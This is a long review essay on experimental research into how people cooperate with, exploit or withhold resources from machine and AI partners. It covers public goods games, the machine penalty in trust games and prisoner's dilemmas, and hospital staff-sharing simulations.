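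One of the model's starkest results depends heavily on a simplification. In a group of four agents and two adaptive players that needed three contributors, the adaptive players hardly ever contributed. But the equations treat the agents as a block, so either all four contribute or none does. If all four contribute, the target is already met, and if none does, the two adaptive players can't reach it, so their choices can't affect whether the group succeeds. If the agents decided separately, two of them might contribute, and one adaptive player's contribution could then determine whether the group met the target.

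The model shows where selfish incentives lead, which may differ from how people actually behave. Terrucha and colleagues note that people in the Brussels experiment earned more on average in mixed groups than in all-human ones, and take this as a hint that they were relying on the agents. But the agents in successful groups contributed only about half the target, so the experiment never tested the model's most striking prediction, that people stop giving when machines cover the whole target.

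### One bot in a group of four

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) used the linear game, where a machine's contributions leave the incentive to contribute unchanged. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds online. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and the software multiplied the common fund by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player got back 0.375 tokens for each token contributed. Some groups saw the bot labelled as human and others as an AI. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not what each player had given.

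The AI label made no detectable difference to contributions, although the researchers expected people to give less with an AI. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people in two-player games often cooperate less with machines, including machines that always cooperate. Under both labels, contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People with an AI gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. A one-off prisoner's dilemma after the main game showed no difference either.

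Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens, or 5% of the endowment. They chose that limit after registering their plan for the study. The limit is about 12% of the average contribution, which was about 41 tokens. The experiment makes it unlikely that people give much less with an AI in this setting, but they might still give a few per cent less.

The uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests. The analysis includes 236 people from about 80 groups, and it treats members of the same group as unrelated, although they spent ten rounds responding to one another. If the average contributions of two people in the same group had a correlation of 0.2, the interval should be roughly 18% wider and would still fall within the limit. With a correlation of 0.5 it should be about 41% wider, and would extend just beyond it. (About a fifth of participants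 also doubted that the group was as described. Leaving them out didn't change the main finding, though it made the estimate less precise.)

The bot's behaviour also had surprisingly little effect. Groups with a bot that gave everything contributed a few tokens more than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant. The statistical model holds constant what others gave in the previous round, which appears to include the bot's own gift, so its estimates can leave out part of the bot's influence. People gave 0.14 tokens more for every extra token that others had given. If that refers to the average of the other three players, replacing a bot that gives nothing with one that gives everything would raise that average by 33 tokens and each person's next contribution by about 5.

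That small increase is the opposite of crowding out. But participants could not see that one player gave 100 tokens every round, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if they had known.

### When people can see who gives

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts (2010) let people see exactly what others gave. They arranged 24 players in a network in which each played a linear public goods game with five neighbours. In some games, a computer secretly played four of the positions and gave either everything or nothing in every round.

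People who had one fully generous computer player as a neighbour gave more than people in all-human networks, and people whose computer neighbour gave nothing gave less. People with two generous computer neighbours gave more than those with none but less than those with one. Suri and Watts concluded that too much generosity tempts people to free ride.

Financial incentives can't explain this, because a token in a linear game earns the same return however generous the neighbours are. The two arrangements also differed in how many people had a generous computer neighbour. When people had one each, almost everyone in the network did, so a person's human neighbours also had a reason to give more. When the researchers placed the computer players in pairs, many people had none nearby. The people next to a pair may have given less because their human neighbours did, rather than because two generous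 players tempted them to give less.

Participants in that study didn't know that any of their neighbours were programs. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), hidden cooperative bots can raise cooperation if they interact with many different people, but groups with identifiable bots do no better than groups without bots. In the undergraduate thesis *Beyond Human Players*, Smith reports that ChatGPT gave more than people did in a public goods game, and that people tended to exploit generous players whether or not they knew which ones were AI. The evidence so far from linear games suggests that a player's generosity affects people more than whether the player is a machine.

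A machine can change the incentive in a linear game if it copies people instead of giving unconditionally. In the game with a multiplier of 1.6, a token returns 0.4 to the player who gives it. If two of the other players are programs that match her contribution, her token leads to two more and she gets back 1.2, which is more than she gave. Hintze (2024) found something similar in a simulation, where only agents that mimicked players made it easier for cooperation to emerge. The matching bot in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment responded too weakly to make contributing profitable. It followed the group's average, so a token returned only about 0.5 to its giver, even counting all the bot's later responses.

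### How far people follow the incentive

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) tested whether people stop cooperating when machines make defecting more profitable. They had 1,997 people play 11 rounds against 20 bots. The game had no common fund, and cooperating earned fewer points than defecting once more than half of the bots cooperated. When 18 of the 20 bots cooperated, a person earned an average of 5.8 points per bot by cooperating and 9 by defecting.

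When most of the bots cooperated, 52% of people still did, down from 64% when the bots were evenly split. Half of the participants cooperated less often in that case, as the simulation by Terrucha and colleagues would predict, but 30% cooperated more often and 20% didn't change. Knowing that the other players were bots changed the cooperation rate by only about one percentage point.

Some of these people may not have understood their incentives, because the researchers deliberately presented the payoffs indirectly. The bots also became more cooperative over the rounds in every game, so part of the fall may be the decline that often occurs when people play a cooperation game repeatedly. Still, the simulation's players all learn from the same payoffs, and real people are more varied.

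Machines may also discourage giving when there is no explicit target. Stanford GSB describes a study in which people read stories about humans or robots disinfecting hospitals during the COVID pandemic. Those who read about robots were less willing to donate to charitable campaigns or volunteer for them. In another study, people saw less need for human contributions after reading about robots that helped. If people think of a good cause as needing a certain amount of help, a robot's help may seem to leave less for them to do. But participants also saw robots as less courageous than human helpers, so the robot stories may simply have inspired them less.

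Generous machines are therefore most likely to reduce human contributions when a fund has a fixed target and people can see that the machines will meet it. They should increase human contributions when people couldn't reach the target without them. If a fund has no target and people see only its total, one generous machine seems to make little difference. The predictions about targets rest mainly on the incentives and the simulation, since nobody in these experiments could leave the whole amount to the machines.

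A designer who wants people to keep contributing could have the machines contribute only part of the target, but the group is then more likely to miss it. Three agents that gave 4 units every round would have guaranteed the target in the Brussels game. When the agents left about half of the target to people, five of the 16 groups failed. Persuading people to contribute may help only briefly. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played collective-risk games in small groups. Some had AI assistants that encouraged them to contribute, with arguments tailored to how much each person cared about others' payoffs. Contributions and success rates rose, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that gave people excuses for being selfish had a larger and longer-lasting effect.

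## Taking advantage of a machine expected to cooperate

In a group, a person who gives little may be reacting to the machines, to the other people or to how close the fund is to its target. A game with one partner removes most of these complications, and researchers have found the machine penalty mainly in such games. (Mutzner and colleagues found no effect of an AI label in their groups.)

Someone may refuse to cooperate with a machine for either of two reasons. She may fear that the machine will defect and leave her with nothing, or she may expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. The machine does badly in both cases, but only the fearful player has a reason to change her mind if she learns that it always cooperates.

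### Telling fear from temptation

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 70 points each, two defectors get 30 each, and a lone defector gets 100 while the partner gets nothing. Defecting earns a player 30 points more whatever the partner does, so we can't tell from a defection alone whether she was guarding against a partner she expected to defect or exploiting one she expected to cooperate.

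One way to find out whether fear or exploitation causes the machine penalty is to ask people what they expect their partner to do before they choose. If fear causes it, people should predict less cooperation from machines than from humans, and those who do predict cooperation should cooperate equally with both. If exploitation causes it, people should predict equal cooperation from both, and those who predict cooperation should still cooperate less with machines.

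Another way is to change the payoffs so that only one motive applies. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, did both. They ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person played one game once, with an anonymous human or an AI agent, for two cents a point in most of the games. The AI was very simple and cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other.

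In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. She faces no risk of defection, because she already knows that her partner has cooperated. In Chicken, two defectors get nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20, so a player who expects her partner to defect does best by cooperating. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 100 each, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does.

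| Game and role | Gain from defecting if the partner cooperates | Gain from defecting if the partner defects | Expected cooperation from a human / AI | Cooperated with a human / AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | −40 | +30 | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | +30 | – | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +30 | +30 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | +30 | −20 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
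| Stag hunt | −50 | +50 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI in the three rows where they could profit by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. The differences were not significant in the other two rows, where a selfish person who expected cooperation would also cooperate. People's predictions about humans and the AI did not differ significantly in any game. Fear does not easily explain this pattern. It also differs from ordinary bias against outsiders, since people who cooperate less with members of another group usually expect less cooperation from them.

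The prisoner's dilemma shows how much each motive could have contributed. Among people who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. Among those who expected defection, the rates were almost the same (7 of 41 with a human and 8 of 49 with the AI). If people had been as optimistic about the AI as about humans but had otherwise chosen as they did, about 38% would have cooperated with the AI instead of 36%, so pessimism accounts for roughly 3 points of the 13-point gap in cooperation.

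However, stated predictions are a rough guide to what people believe. Of the 46 first players in the trust game who predicted that the AI would betray them, 31 trusted it anyway, even though they would get nothing if they were right. The bonus depended only on the game, so nobody earned more by predicting carefully. In most games, Karpus and colleagues varied whether people predicted before or after choosing, and found that the order made no difference to their choices.

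The second player's choice in the trust game avoids these problems because it does not depend on a prediction. It also produced by far the largest gap. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken were significant on one-sided tests but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on two-sided ones.

People might also defect because they want to beat a machine. The stag hunt tests this because a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of her partner but gives up 50 points. Few people did this against the AI, so a desire to win can't be the main explanation. Fear may have had a small effect in this game, though. Karpus and colleagues found that people who expected the AI to cooperate were less confident about it than people who expected the same of a human, and slightly fewer of them cooperated.

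### Repaying a kindness

In the trust game, the first player may cooperate because she hopes to earn 70 points instead of 30, so the second player could tell herself that she owes her partner nothing. Karpus and colleagues designed their last experiment to remove this excuse. The first player passes the decision to the second, who can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back. If she passes it back, the first player chooses between a dollar each and two dollars for herself. Passing it back therefore cannot earn the second player anything extra and may leave her with nothing.

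When a human partner had passed the decision back, 43% of first players split the money equally, compared with 22% when an AI had. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

Participants in the original experiments read that developers were making the AI respond to outcomes much as people do, which may have encouraged them to expect human-like behaviour. In follow-up experiments, some participants did not read this description and still did not expect less cooperation from the AI than from a human. Others read that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Both groups still exploited the AI in the trust game, but the evidence from Chicken was weaker than in the original experiments.

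### The United States and Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar stakes, and compared these players with the 604 Americans who had played earlier.

| Share who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
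|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The researchers conclude that people in Japan don't exploit machines, but the data are too weak to support this. Second players there cooperated ten percentage points less with the AI, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed across the two games. The data much better support the claim that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

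The countries also differed in how guilty people felt after exploiting a partner. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans reported an average of 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants reported an average of 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human. Karpus and colleagues mention earlier research in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions, but did not ask their own participants about this.

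Something other than nationality may explain all of these differences. The Japanese participants came from a different online marketplace, played later and were older on average. The difference in the trust game remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory, but they could not adjust for every difference between users of the two marketplaces.

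### Machines that play for a person

In most of these games, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study of the prisoner's dilemma, the artificial agent acted on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in single-round games, but they cooperated less with the agent when they played a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also recorded what people expected. When people expected cooperation, they were more likely to exploit an agent than a human.

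The single-round result conflicts with the American one. Perhaps people hesitate to exploit a machine once when somebody else will be harmed, though that would make it odd that they exploited it over several rounds, when the harm could add up. Over several rounds, they may have expected the agent to forgive a defection more readily than a person would.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in which the machine also played for a real person. In it, 2,905 people played five two-player games, and ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who received the money whoever made the decision. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a trust game, a coordination game and the ultimatum game. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they name the same one of five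 planets. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten units and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing.

| Participant's choice | Partner decides personally | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after the partner trusted them (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
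| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Names the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All six differences were significant, but exploitation cannot explain all of them. A player who declines to trust ChatGPT with money gives up a possible gain, so she presumably fears that it will keep the money. Fear also best explains the result in the stag hunt. The fall there was six percentage points, the same as in the American stag hunt, where a sample of 205 people was too small to show whether the fall was real. Nobody can exploit anybody in the coordination game, and people may have found it hard to guess which planet a chatbot would name.

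The amount returned fell by about 8%. This drop is the clearest sign of something other than fear, because the partner has already shown trust. The drop in the American trust game was much larger, with the share of second players who repaid their partner's trust falling by more than half. The two results are not directly comparable, because one game let people return any amount and the other offered two options. Still, the real person behind ChatGPT may have made people less willing to exploit it.

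Participants said the AI was less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They were partly right, since ChatGPT returned little when someone trusted it but always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Because it was generous, average earnings in several games were higher with ChatGPT involved than without it, even though people cooperated less with it.

In some versions of the experiment, players could let ChatGPT make a decision for them without their partner finding out. They did so 41% of the time, and they expected others to do it often. Yet players who did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as if they were playing with a human. Dvorak and colleagues summarised everyone's choices in an index of how much they added to the players' earnings. The index averaged 0.69 for choices towards known humans, 0.65 for choices towards ChatGPT, and 0.71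 when players did not know which they faced. If these uncertain players had weighed the two possibilities by how often people actually delegated, their average would have been about 0.67.

So uncertainty seems to work in the machine's favour. People may give a partner the benefit of the doubt when they could be wronging a human, although in this experiment a human bore the consequences either way. The format may also have mattered, because participants who knew who was deciding made two choices side by side, one for a human and one for ChatGPT, while those in the uncertain condition made only one. Seeing the two choices together may have suggested to participants that they should differ.

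### Playing a person after playing a bot

Treating machines worse than people might have little wider importance if it did not affect how people treat each other. Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested whether it does in two experiments with 4,171 Americans, reported in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten with another. The first partner was always a program, but some participants believed it was a person. The second partner was a person, and Harrell and Traeger told every participant so.

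People who knew that their first partner was a bot cooperated less with it, and then also cooperated less with their second partner. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating with the second partner were about half those of people who thought they had just played a human (an odds ratio of 0.48). In the second experiment, the odds ratio was 0.74. For someone who would otherwise cooperate in 60% of rounds, these ratios mean cooperating in about 42% and 53% of rounds.

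The second figure is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people who had played the same kind of partner, so two people who had both played a bot could make each other less cooperative. People who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not a real person. In the second experiment, people were paired at random, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

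The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person they played. Some first partners always cooperated, some always defected, some chose at random, and some played tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. People who had played a cooperative or tit-for-tat partner were more cooperative afterwards than those whose partner had chosen at random, and people who had played a constant defector became less cooperative over the following rounds. This carried over about as strongly from bots as from supposed humans, though in the second experiment the benefit of a pleasant bot wore off within about five rounds.

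These experiments can't show whether contact with bots makes people more selfish, because neither included people who played only the second partner. Playing a bot may have made people less cooperative, or playing someone they believed was human may have put them in a more cooperative mood. Either would produce the same difference, but only the first would be a reason to worry about bots.

### Why people exploit machines

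A lack of guilt about exploiting AI fits the American results well. Only people who had exploited a partner reported their guilt, so the comparison leaves out anyone whom guilt had stopped. This could distort the comparison, but in the trust game it should make the difference in guilt look smaller than it is. Only a quarter of American second players exploited a human, while two-thirds exploited the AI. Those who exploited a human were presumably the people least troubled by doing so, yet they still felt guiltier than those who exploited the AI.

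Guilt doesn't fully explain why people exploit a partner. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported more guilt than Americans who exploited a human, yet a larger share of Japanese second players exploited their partner (44% against 25%). People in the two countries may use the guilt scale differently. None of these experiments manipulated guilt, so its link to people's choices remains a correlation. Harrell and Traeger measured empathy before play began. People who expected a bot reported less empathy for their partner, and adjusting for this moved the odds ratio for later cooperation with a human from 0.74 to 0.82. Lower empathy could therefore explain some, but not all, of the difference.

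Many other studies suggest that people care less about machine partners without trusting them less. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which machine and human partners performed equally well. People were less generous to machines and felt less moral concern, including guilt, about how they treated them, but they trusted both kinds of partner about equally. On average, they also behaved no differently in strategic economic games, so the machine penalty may not appear in every setting. This average could hide a real effect, however, if it combines games in which players gain by exploiting their partner with games in which they don't.

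The lack of a human victim may only partly explain why people feel no guilt about exploiting a machine. In the repeated games of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, people continued to exploit the machine even when a person received its earnings, and Dvorak and colleagues' participants returned less to ChatGPT even though a human bore the loss. Still, having a victim probably makes some difference. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined what another human earned.

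The idea that people exploit machines because machines don't retaliate is harder to defend. In a one-round game, an anonymous human can't retaliate either, so this idea cannot explain the gap in the American trust game. Tit-for-tat bots always retaliate, yet in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment people cooperated with them much less than with supposed humans who played the same way. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 2,000 people who played a public goods game in which players could reward or punish each other. Punishment made people cooperate more with partners they took for machines, but they still cooperated less with them than with supposed humans unless punishment was combined with rewards.

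Retaliation does affect how much people cooperate, even if it doesn't explain the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, which mostly played tit-for-tat. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Against a tit-for-tat player in this game, always cooperating earns 150 points on average and always defecting earns 105, so exploitation lowers a player's score. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated with the model at least as often as with a human. People have also cooperated as much with other agents as with humans, including the "fair" agent in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024).

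The remaining explanation is that people apply weaker norms to machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, notes that cooperative norms often apply differently to machines than to humans. If people feel less bound to return a machine's favours, they might also feel less need to punish its offences. Harrell and Traeger found something like this. By the seventh round, people cooperated more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same. (They may only have been testing whether the bot would respond.)

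But if people had one norm for machines and a stricter one for humans, playing a bot should not affect how they treat the next person. The spillover is hard to explain this way unless the norms shift with experience, or unless the supposed human partners raised cooperation. A change in empathy that outlasts the game would explain it better. Weak guilt combined with weak norms seems the most plausible account, though the two may be hard to separate, since people tend to feel guilty about breaking norms they accept.

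### Whether it is selfish

An American second player who took 100 points instead of 70 earned 60 cents more. With a human partner, this lowered the two players' combined real-money payout from 140 points to 100, so she gained at the expense of both her partner and the joint result. With an AI partner, whose points nobody could spend, it raised the real-money payout from 70 points to 100, and only the researchers who paid her lost anything.

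The two-thirds of second players who kept the extra 60 cents were not self-regarding in a way that should trouble anyone. Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. The other third of the second players are the ones who need explaining, because they gave up 60 cents so that a program could have some points. They may have cooperated out of habit or because they like to think of themselves as fair.

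They also doubt that many machines will ever work without benefiting anyone. In their example, a driver must decide whether to let a self-driving car join the traffic. If the car has passengers, pushing ahead delays them and is as selfish as it would be with a human driver. People who learn in harmless settings that machines can be exploited may keep exploiting them when it harms someone, but the experiments don't follow anyone from one setting to the other.

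The games in which a person received the machine's earnings are therefore better evidence of selfishness than the original games, but their results are less striking. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found exploitation only when people played repeatedly, and Dvorak and colleagues found a modest drop in what people returned. Karpus and colleagues expect people's treatment of a machine to depend on their social distance from whoever benefits from the machine. An empty self-driving taxi would be a hard case, because the passenger waiting for it loses time but is out of sight.

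## Withholding shared resources from an automated partner

A hospital scheduler who refuses to lend an idle nurse is harder to judge than a player who takes 100 points instead of 70 in a one-round game. The player gains at her partner's expense and can't claim she will need the points later, whereas the scheduler may need the nurse in two minutes.

### Why a hospital unit keeps a reserve

*Colliding Dilemmas* (Stephens, Woods and colleagues, 2011) calls this kind of spare capacity a margin of maneuver, meaning the extra resources and possible actions that let a unit keep working when demand suddenly rises. The paper draws on studies of how emergency departments deal with the rest of the hospital and distinguishes three ways a unit can secure such a margin.

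A unit using a defensive strategy protects its own resources to another unit's detriment. One intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until the department had finished tests or treatments. This kept the intensive care unit's beds and nurses free, but the emergency department had to look after very sick patients for longer. Some units also practise "bed hiding", keeping a reservation on a bed they don't need yet.

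An autonomous strategy rearranges what a unit already has. One emergency department set up a separate area for psychiatric patients where one nurse could watch up to six of them. A cooperative strategy creates a reserve that several units can use. For example, an emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold admitted patients waiting for a ward bed, and the inpatient services agreed to provide the nurses.

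Bed hiding comes closest to hoarding, but even that can be prudent. Suppose a nurse treats one patient a minute. The neighbouring hospital has work for her for the next two minutes, and then a rush begins at her own hospital. If the neighbour sends her back promptly, lending her means two more patients are treated. If the neighbour keeps her idle for the first four minutes of the rush, her own hospital treats four fewer patients, and the two hospitals together treat two fewer than if she had stayed. A scheduler who refuses to lend her is hoarding by definition, but if the scheduler has good reason to expect a slow return, refusing is better for the two hospitals' patients as a whole.

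When one unit withholds resources, other units respond. When wards delayed taking patients, one emergency department moved admitted patients into the wards' hallways without asking. Stephens and colleagues argue that such exchanges at best move the burden between units and at worst shrink the hospital's total reserve. Their evidence is a set of cases, which can't show how often this happens, and they leave open whether a defensive strategy sometimes produces a better overall result.

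### Lending staff on request

Chiou and John Lee ran two hospital simulation experiments with 36 people each. Participants had to decide whether to share staff whenever a neighboring automated agent asked for them. Everyone played four trials, two with a more cooperative agent and two with a less cooperative one, and received ten dollars for the hour.

Each trial had five stretches of 96 seconds. Five patients arrived in a medium stretch, two in a slow one and eight in a fast one. In the first experiment, participants had their slow stretch early and their fast stretch late, with medium stretches before, between and after. The second experiment reversed the order. The agent always had the opposite pattern.

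Each treatment took a minute and occupied one nurse throughout, so a hospital with three nurses could treat at most 4.8 patients in 96 seconds. A hospital needed five nurses to keep up with a fast stretch and two for a slow one. In the three medium stretches, both hospitals needed all of their own nurses.

How readily an agent lent staff depended on how many patients were waiting in its own hospital:

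| Patients waiting at the agent's hospital | More cooperative agent accepts | Less cooperative agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 100% of requests | 50% of requests |
| 3 or 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 or 6 | 50% | None |

The more cooperative agent also checked that the participant had the right kind of staff available before asking for them, while the less cooperative one asked whenever it needed somebody. Both agents' requests covered the participant's controls until she answered.

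Lent staff stayed with the borrower until the borrower agreed to send them back. With three or four patients waiting, the more cooperative agent would give up a nurse after 1.3 requests on average, and the less cooperative one after four. With five or six waiting, the less cooperative agent would not give her up at all. A participant who lent it less may therefore have been protecting her reserve, and not punishing the agent. (Nobody told participants these rates, so they would have had to learn from the agent's refusals.)

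Chiou measured how often each side agreed to lend staff that it had available. Another measure, which Chiou calls reciprocity, compares the totals over a whole trial:

reciprocity = (staff lent to the agent − staff borrowed from it) / staff borrowed from it

A score of zero means that a person lent as many staff as she borrowed.

| | More cooperative agent | Less cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
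| Agent accepted people's requests, first experiment | 54% | 28% |
| People accepted the agent's requests, first experiment | 35.8% | 23% |
| Reciprocity, first experiment | −19% | +10% |
| Reciprocity, second experiment | +36% | +38% |

People lent more readily to the agent that lent more readily to them. They accepted a larger number of its requests as well as a larger percentage, so the difference wasn't just a result of the less cooperative agent asking more often. When Chiou divided each person's acceptance rate by the agent's, the average was 71% with the more cooperative agent and 95% with the other. The ratio was higher with the less cooperative agent because both sides refused most requests, which made their rates similar, and not because people were kinder to it.

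### Whether people took advantage of the generous agent

Chiou concludes that participants as a group did not exploit the more cooperative agent, which would have meant asking it for staff often and refusing to lend any back. In the first experiment, they asked this agent for staff less often than they asked the other one, and they agreed to more of its requests.

The reciprocity scores are weak evidence to the contrary, because they depend so much on the order of events that they show little about how generous people are. In the first experiment, people lent the generous agent 19% fewer staff than they borrowed from it. They had their quiet period first, so they did most of their lending in the first half and most of their borrowing in the second, and the trial ended before they had another quiet period in which to lend staff in return. In the second experiment, where the rush came first,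 people lent the same agent 36% more staff than they borrowed.

People with a generous partner also have to lend more to get the same score. Suppose one agent lends a person ten members of staff and another lends her five. If she lends the first agent eight and the second an average of five and a half, she has helped the first more, but she scores −20% with it and +10% with the second.

Joint scores were higher with the more cooperative agent in both experiments, though only slightly in the first. In the second, people who had started with the less cooperative agent also had lower joint scores. An agent that lends more readily can raise the joint score by itself, so these differences don't show how much people's own behaviour contributed.

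The experiments show that a pair can treat more patients even when the person returns fewer staff. A nurse adds to the joint score only while treating someone. If, during their own rush, participants in the first experiment had lent as many staff as they had borrowed, they would have sent nurses from a hospital with a queue to a quieter one. With the less cooperative agent, people lent more than they borrowed and the joint score was lower. Chiou suggests that both hospitals might have done better if people had kept slightly more of the staff they borrowed.

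Participants in these experiments had much less financial incentive to act selfishly than people in the games who exploited machines for money. They received the same ten dollars however many patients they treated, so they earned nothing extra by keeping the agent's staff idle. We therefore can't infer from these results what schedulers would do if their pay depended on their own hospital's total.

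### Asking too late

People were slow to ask for help in the second experiment, where their rush came early. Their requests peaked near the end of the busy half of the trial, rather than about halfway through it as in the first experiment, and by then patients had piled up. People were still using their staff to clear the backlog when the agent's own rush began, and the agent had to ask for staff far more often.

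Chiou attributes the delay to cognitive tunnelling, in which people under sudden pressure narrow their attention to the immediate task. Participants were busy moving patients into rooms and overlooked the staff next door. They were still willing to lend when a request interrupted them, even during their own rush. Because the agents asked so often, participants accepted more requests than the agents did over the whole trial, but a smaller share of those they received.

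These participants asked for staff late and often agreed to the agent's requests, whereas someone who was hoarding would have asked for staff before needing them and refused to let them go afterwards. In Stephens and colleagues' terms, this is an autonomous strategy rather than a defensive one. Stephens and colleagues left open whether sudden demand tends to push units towards defensive or autonomous behaviour. In this experiment, it mostly made people forget about the neighbouring unit.

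That explanation fits the timing of the requests, but Chiou did not measure attention directly. People in the first experiment had also watched the agent ask for staff during its early rush and may have learned from it. Participants in the second experiment had no such example when their own rush began. Oddly, they did not learn to ask earlier, even though the rush came at the same point in all four trials.

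The late requests don't rule out hoarding. In the first experiment, people refused nearly two-thirds of the more cooperative agent's requests for staff they had. Some of those refusals may well have been hoarding, but the percentages can't show how many. A surgeon can be free for a few seconds between patients, and refusing to lend her then is ordinary scheduling. Chiou counted the requests without judging whether accepting them made sense. To find hoarding in the records, a researcher would need to check whether the participant had a patient waiting for that member of staff at the time of each refusal.

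### Giving staff without being asked

In a follow-up with 50 new participants, Chiou removed requests. Each side could only send staff to the other, and the recipient could not decline them. Chiou expected people to share more under this rule, partly because earlier research had found that unprompted gifts build more trust than negotiated exchanges. Someone who can only give also has to think about what her partner needs. *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (Chiou, Lee and Su, 2019), published later, covers both kinds of exchange.

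Everyone in the follow-up had their rush first. Half worked with an agent that detected which kind of staff they had run out of and sent that kind. The other half worked with an agent that responded to a shortage by sending any idle staff member at random. The second agent also sent staff less readily when its own waiting room filled up.

Pairs treated an average of 36.0 patients, compared with 32.6 when people had to ask and events came in the same order. Chiou does not attribute the increase to the new rule alone, because the interface had also changed and the agents acted faster. The average was slightly below the 37 patients that, by Chiou's calculation, two fast, expert schedulers could have treated between them without sharing. Real participants were slower, so they may have gained from sharing, but the average does not show that they did.

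The two agents produced almost the same joint scores, and people sent them about the same number of staff in total. But people reciprocated more with the careless agent, sending it 13% to 18% more staff than they received from it, compared with 5% to 6% more for the considerate one. Much of the difference arose during people's own rush, when they should have been keeping staff but were sending back staff they could not use.

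So the group with the higher reciprocity score was cooperating less well. Chiou points out that keeping useful staff during a rush can be cooperative, even though it lowers a person's score on a measure of returned favours. Participants hardly noticed the considerate agent's restraint. One participant paired with it often felt that the two hospitals were sending each other staff that neither needed.

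Another participant put their own patients first, even when the agent's waiting room was red, because they didn't know whether the agent's strategy was any good and feared it would waste any staff it received. About 13 people commented on the agent's competence. Someone who doubts her partner's competence can keep a nurse for the sake of the patients rather than out of greed or inattention, and she would be right to do so if the doubt were justified.

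Participants in the follow-up also hoarded staff, apparently without intending to. They often put a patient and a nurse in a room before they had the doctor or surgeon needed to start treatment, which left the nurse idle and unavailable to either hospital. Chiou had programmed the agents never to do this so that they would not hoard staff by accident. Participants may have filled rooms early to have less to keep track of. This also misled the agents, which sent more staff because the participant had no spare nurse.

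### Harvesting from a common pool

In the hospital simulation, each side starts with its own staff. Other experiments give everyone access to one pool, such as a fishery, that regrows if people leave enough in it. Suppose four players share a pool of 100 units, and whatever remains after each round grows by 20%. If each takes 4 units, the remaining 84 grow back to just over 100, so the players can keep taking 4 each round indefinitely. After ten rounds, each has 40 units, compared with 25 if they empty the pool in the first round and leave nothing to regrow.

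*How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports on 351 people who each played three games of this type with three computer partners. The partners played tit for tat as a group, so a participant could earn the most by learning to sustain the pool. Most people improved by the third game, but only 32 of the 351 (9.12%) found a sustainable strategy that earned more than short-term harvesting.

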